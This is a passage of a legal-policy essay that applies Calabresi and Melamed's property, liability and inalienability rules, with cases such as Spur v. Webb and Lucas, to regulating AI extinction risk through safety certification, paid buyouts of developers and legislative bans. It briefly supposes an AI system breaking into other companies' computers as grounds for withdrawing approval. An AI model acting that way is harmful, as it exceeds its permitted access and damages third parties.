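The rule then depends on the verification. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the safety case is unsound, and that the risk is 1% if it is. By the formula that Johnson borrowed for the black-hole case, the total risk is about 11 in a million, which is 11 times the limit, even though the system passed. The body that checks the system would therefore have to be nearly certain of its own methods. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so no honest body could issue the certificate, and the rule would for now work as a ban.

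That could change as the science improves, and there would be commercial pressure to declare that it had. The standard would have to apply to all systems together, since 100 approved systems, each with an independent risk of one in a million, would pose a combined risk of about one in 10,000. Approval could also be withdrawn, for example if a system began breaking into other companies' computers. Withdrawal would help against a survivable disaster, and against extinction if the system showed warning signs first.

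In several lawsuits against AI developers, including Florida's, the plaintiffs ask for something close to this but without the payment. Once a court lifted such an order, people would bear the remaining risk without compensation.

### Paying a developer to stop

Under rule four, people who dislike an activity can end it if they cover its owner's loss. The standard example is still the Arizona feedlot case, *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb*. In 1959 the developer Del Webb began planning a retirement town on a site that already had about 25 cattle feedlots and dairies within seven miles. Spur bought its feedlot in 1960 and enlarged it from 35 to 114 acres while the town grew towards it.

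According to ELR's *Spur Indus., Inc. v. Del E. Webb Dev. Co* (1972), the court held that flies and smells had made a lawful feedlot a public nuisance, and that Webb could sue because it was losing sales. The court made Webb help pay to close the feedlot because Webb had knowingly brought people into a farming area. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1975) described the decision in similarly narrow terms, as one about a completely new town on former farmland.

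Rule four has an advantage over rule two for extinction risk. Rule two requires someone to put a value on eight billion lives, whereas rule four requires someone to value the loss to a few companies, which accountants can do. Calabresi and Melamed point out that the cost of setting a price may be much lower on one side of a dispute than on the other, and that this can be a reason to choose one liability rule over the other. Payment under rule four also comes before any disaster, while people are still alive to make and receive it.

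The compensation is hard to collect. If only the people who sued had to pay, everyone else would wait for them to sue. If a court tried to charge everyone who benefited, it would have to work out how much safety was worth to each person, including those who denied that they were in danger. Calabresi and Melamed therefore expect rule four to come mostly from political bodies, which can stop an activity, compensate its owner and raise the money through taxes. The government then makes the decision, and a citizen who wants the project stopped has only her vote. Very few individuals could afford to buy out an AI company.

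### Would the state have to compensate AI companies?

In the United States, a laboratory's right to compensation probably depends on whether the government takes it over or only restricts it. If the government seized a company's computers and models for its own use, it would almost certainly owe just compensation under the Fifth Amendment. If it only forbade the company to build certain systems, it might owe nothing. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when Kansas banned alcohol, reasoning that a state does not take property by stopping a harmful use of it.

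Later decisions favor owners more. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a state must normally pay if a regulation leaves land with no economic value, unless the use it forbids was already unlawful, for instance as a nuisance. An AI company would usually keep considerable value after a ban on more advanced systems, because it could keep selling its existing ones. Its claim would be even weaker if a court had already found the forbidden work to be a public nuisance, as the non-profits in San Francisco are asking a court to do.

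A legislature could decide to compensate AI companies even if it didn't have to. Buying out five companies worth $1 trillion each would cost $5 trillion, or $625 for every person on Earth. If the United States paid alone, the cost would be nearly $15,000 per resident, and everyone else would be protected for free. Based on the American value of a statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, so the buyout would still be worth far more than it cost if the risk was that high and no other company took up the work.

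Market value is probably too much to pay, though. A company's share price includes expected profits from creating a danger it doesn't pay for. A company worth $1 trillion might be worth nothing if it had to bear the $1 trillion in expected harm from the project that might cause a $100 trillion disaster. Paying it the full $1 trillion would mean buying back a freedom the public never agreed to give it.

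*Spur* suggests a smaller sum, since Webb owed only a reasonable part of the cost of moving or closing the feedlot, not everything the business might have earned. A similar payment to an AI company might cover cancelled leases, wages for dismissed staff and the cost of moving its computers to safer work.

The moral reason for paying is also weaker than it was in Arizona. Calabresi and Melamed observe that rule four can respect a claim based on having been there first. The cattle were there before the retired people, but AI companies have no such claim because the public was there first. A standing promise of compensation would also reward people for starting dangerous projects just to be paid to abandon them. A government could limit this by paying only for investments made before it announced the policy.

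Rule four therefore works equally well for a survivable disaster and for extinction, as long as the government acts in time. But it requires the people in danger to pay for their own safety, which many would regard as closer to a ransom than a right. They might still prefer this to relying on damages, since nobody would be alive to collect them after extinction.

### A ban that nobody can sell

An inalienability rule would forbid the project even if people were willing to accept the risk. One of the reasons Calabresi and Melamed give for such a rule applies to dangers to third parties. In their example, a polluter wants to buy land in a neighbourhood with many residents. The state could charge a tax on the sale equal to the harm the residents would suffer. But if the tax would obviously be more than any polluter would pay, the state may as well forbid the sale and avoid the effort of calculating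 it.

This fits a 1% risk of extinction well. The state doesn't need to know whether the right charge is $118 trillion or $800 trillion, because no developer can pay either. It fits a one-in-a-million risk less well, because some developers might be able to raise $80 billion.

The other reason is that some harms can't be measured in an acceptable way. If Taney sells himself into slavery, people who hate slavery suffer, but there are too many of them to join in paying him not to. A court can't put an objective figure on their distress, so it can't charge the slave owner for it. Calabresi and Melamed conclude that the state must either ignore the harm or, if it judges the harm great enough, forbid the sale. They thought this applied mostly to moral distress but allowed that other harms might be just as hard to value. They later mention the fear that future generations will inherit a dangerous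 environment they are powerless to reverse.

The argument applies more strongly to extinction than to slavery in one respect, because the state can hardly ignore a serious chance of extinction. But it justifies forbidding a harm only if the harm is great enough. People dispute the probability of extinction, though not its severity, and the argument doesn't help a legislature estimate that probability. The benefits are also hard to measure if they might include 1,400 years of life.

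Calabresi and Melamed thought it unrealistic to forbid all pollution and suggested using inalienability to limit its level instead. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on how capable a system may be. Ordinary liability could continue to apply below the limit, where the worst accidents are survivable and a company can pay for them. Banning every system that might cause $10 billion in harm would give up much useful technology to prevent losses that damages could cover.

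In practice, a ban is easier to lift than an individual veto, even though nobody can sell an inalienable right. A developer would need eight billion agreements to lift a universal veto, whereas a legislature can lift a ban by changing the law. This is why Calabresi and Melamed compare an inalienable right to one that belongs to the public as a whole. Being easier to lift is an advantage if research later shows that a system is safe. It is also a weakness, because companies can lobby a legislature, and a bare majority could then expose everyone else to the risk.

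A ban also has losers. Suppose a man has two years to live, and AI would cure him and give him another 40 years, but with a 20% chance of killing everyone. His life expectancy would be 32 years with the project and two without it, so the ban shortens it by 30 years. The person who would have accepted a 1% risk for $3,000 loses a smaller opportunity to improve her life. She might reasonably complain that richer people, who have more to lose from the gamble, were making the decision for her.

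Calabresi and Melamed warn that a ban on selling a right may serve people other than those it claims to protect. A town might forbid its residents to sell their right to clean water to a chemical factory, supposedly for their own good. The ban might really serve the owners of a seaside resort, while townspeople who needed jobs at the factory stayed unemployed. Someone judging an AI ban should likewise ask who gains from it. If it stopped new systems but left existing ones on the market, it would protect established companies from competition and might raise their profits.

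But the dying man's complaint has limits. A ban on selling kidneys overrides a person's decision about his own body, often for his own good, while the man who wants the AI project is also deciding about everyone else's life.

Nozick's principle of compensation may still entitle him to something, but his claim might be weak because the principle covers only disadvantages relative to a normal life, and nobody else has the cure either. A more generous society could spend some of what it saved by avoiding the danger on medical research and help for the poor. That would compensate the people who lost most from the ban, whereas rule four would compensate the companies.

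### The five rules on two kinds of disaster

| Rule | Who can stop the project? | Survivable AI disaster | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding vote with payment | A minority larger than the threshold allows | Voters could secure a fund and safety terms, but no worldwide vote exists. | Payment must come first, and for some outvoted people no sum is enough. |
| Self-assessed prices | Anyone who can afford the tax on a very high price | Among billions of people, honesty hardly pays. | Sincere refusers are taxed for refusing. |
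| Consent until a safety standard is met | Anyone before approval, nobody afterwards | The standard makes a disaster less likely, and damages can cover some of the rest. | Payment becomes affordable if the risk is tiny, but nobody can yet verify that. |
| Payment to the developer (rule four) | A government that pays | Works if the government acts before the disaster. | Works in the same way, but the people in danger pay. |
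| Inalienability (a ban) | The legislature | Too strict where the company could pay for the harm. | Fits a serious risk, at the expense of people who would have accepted it. |
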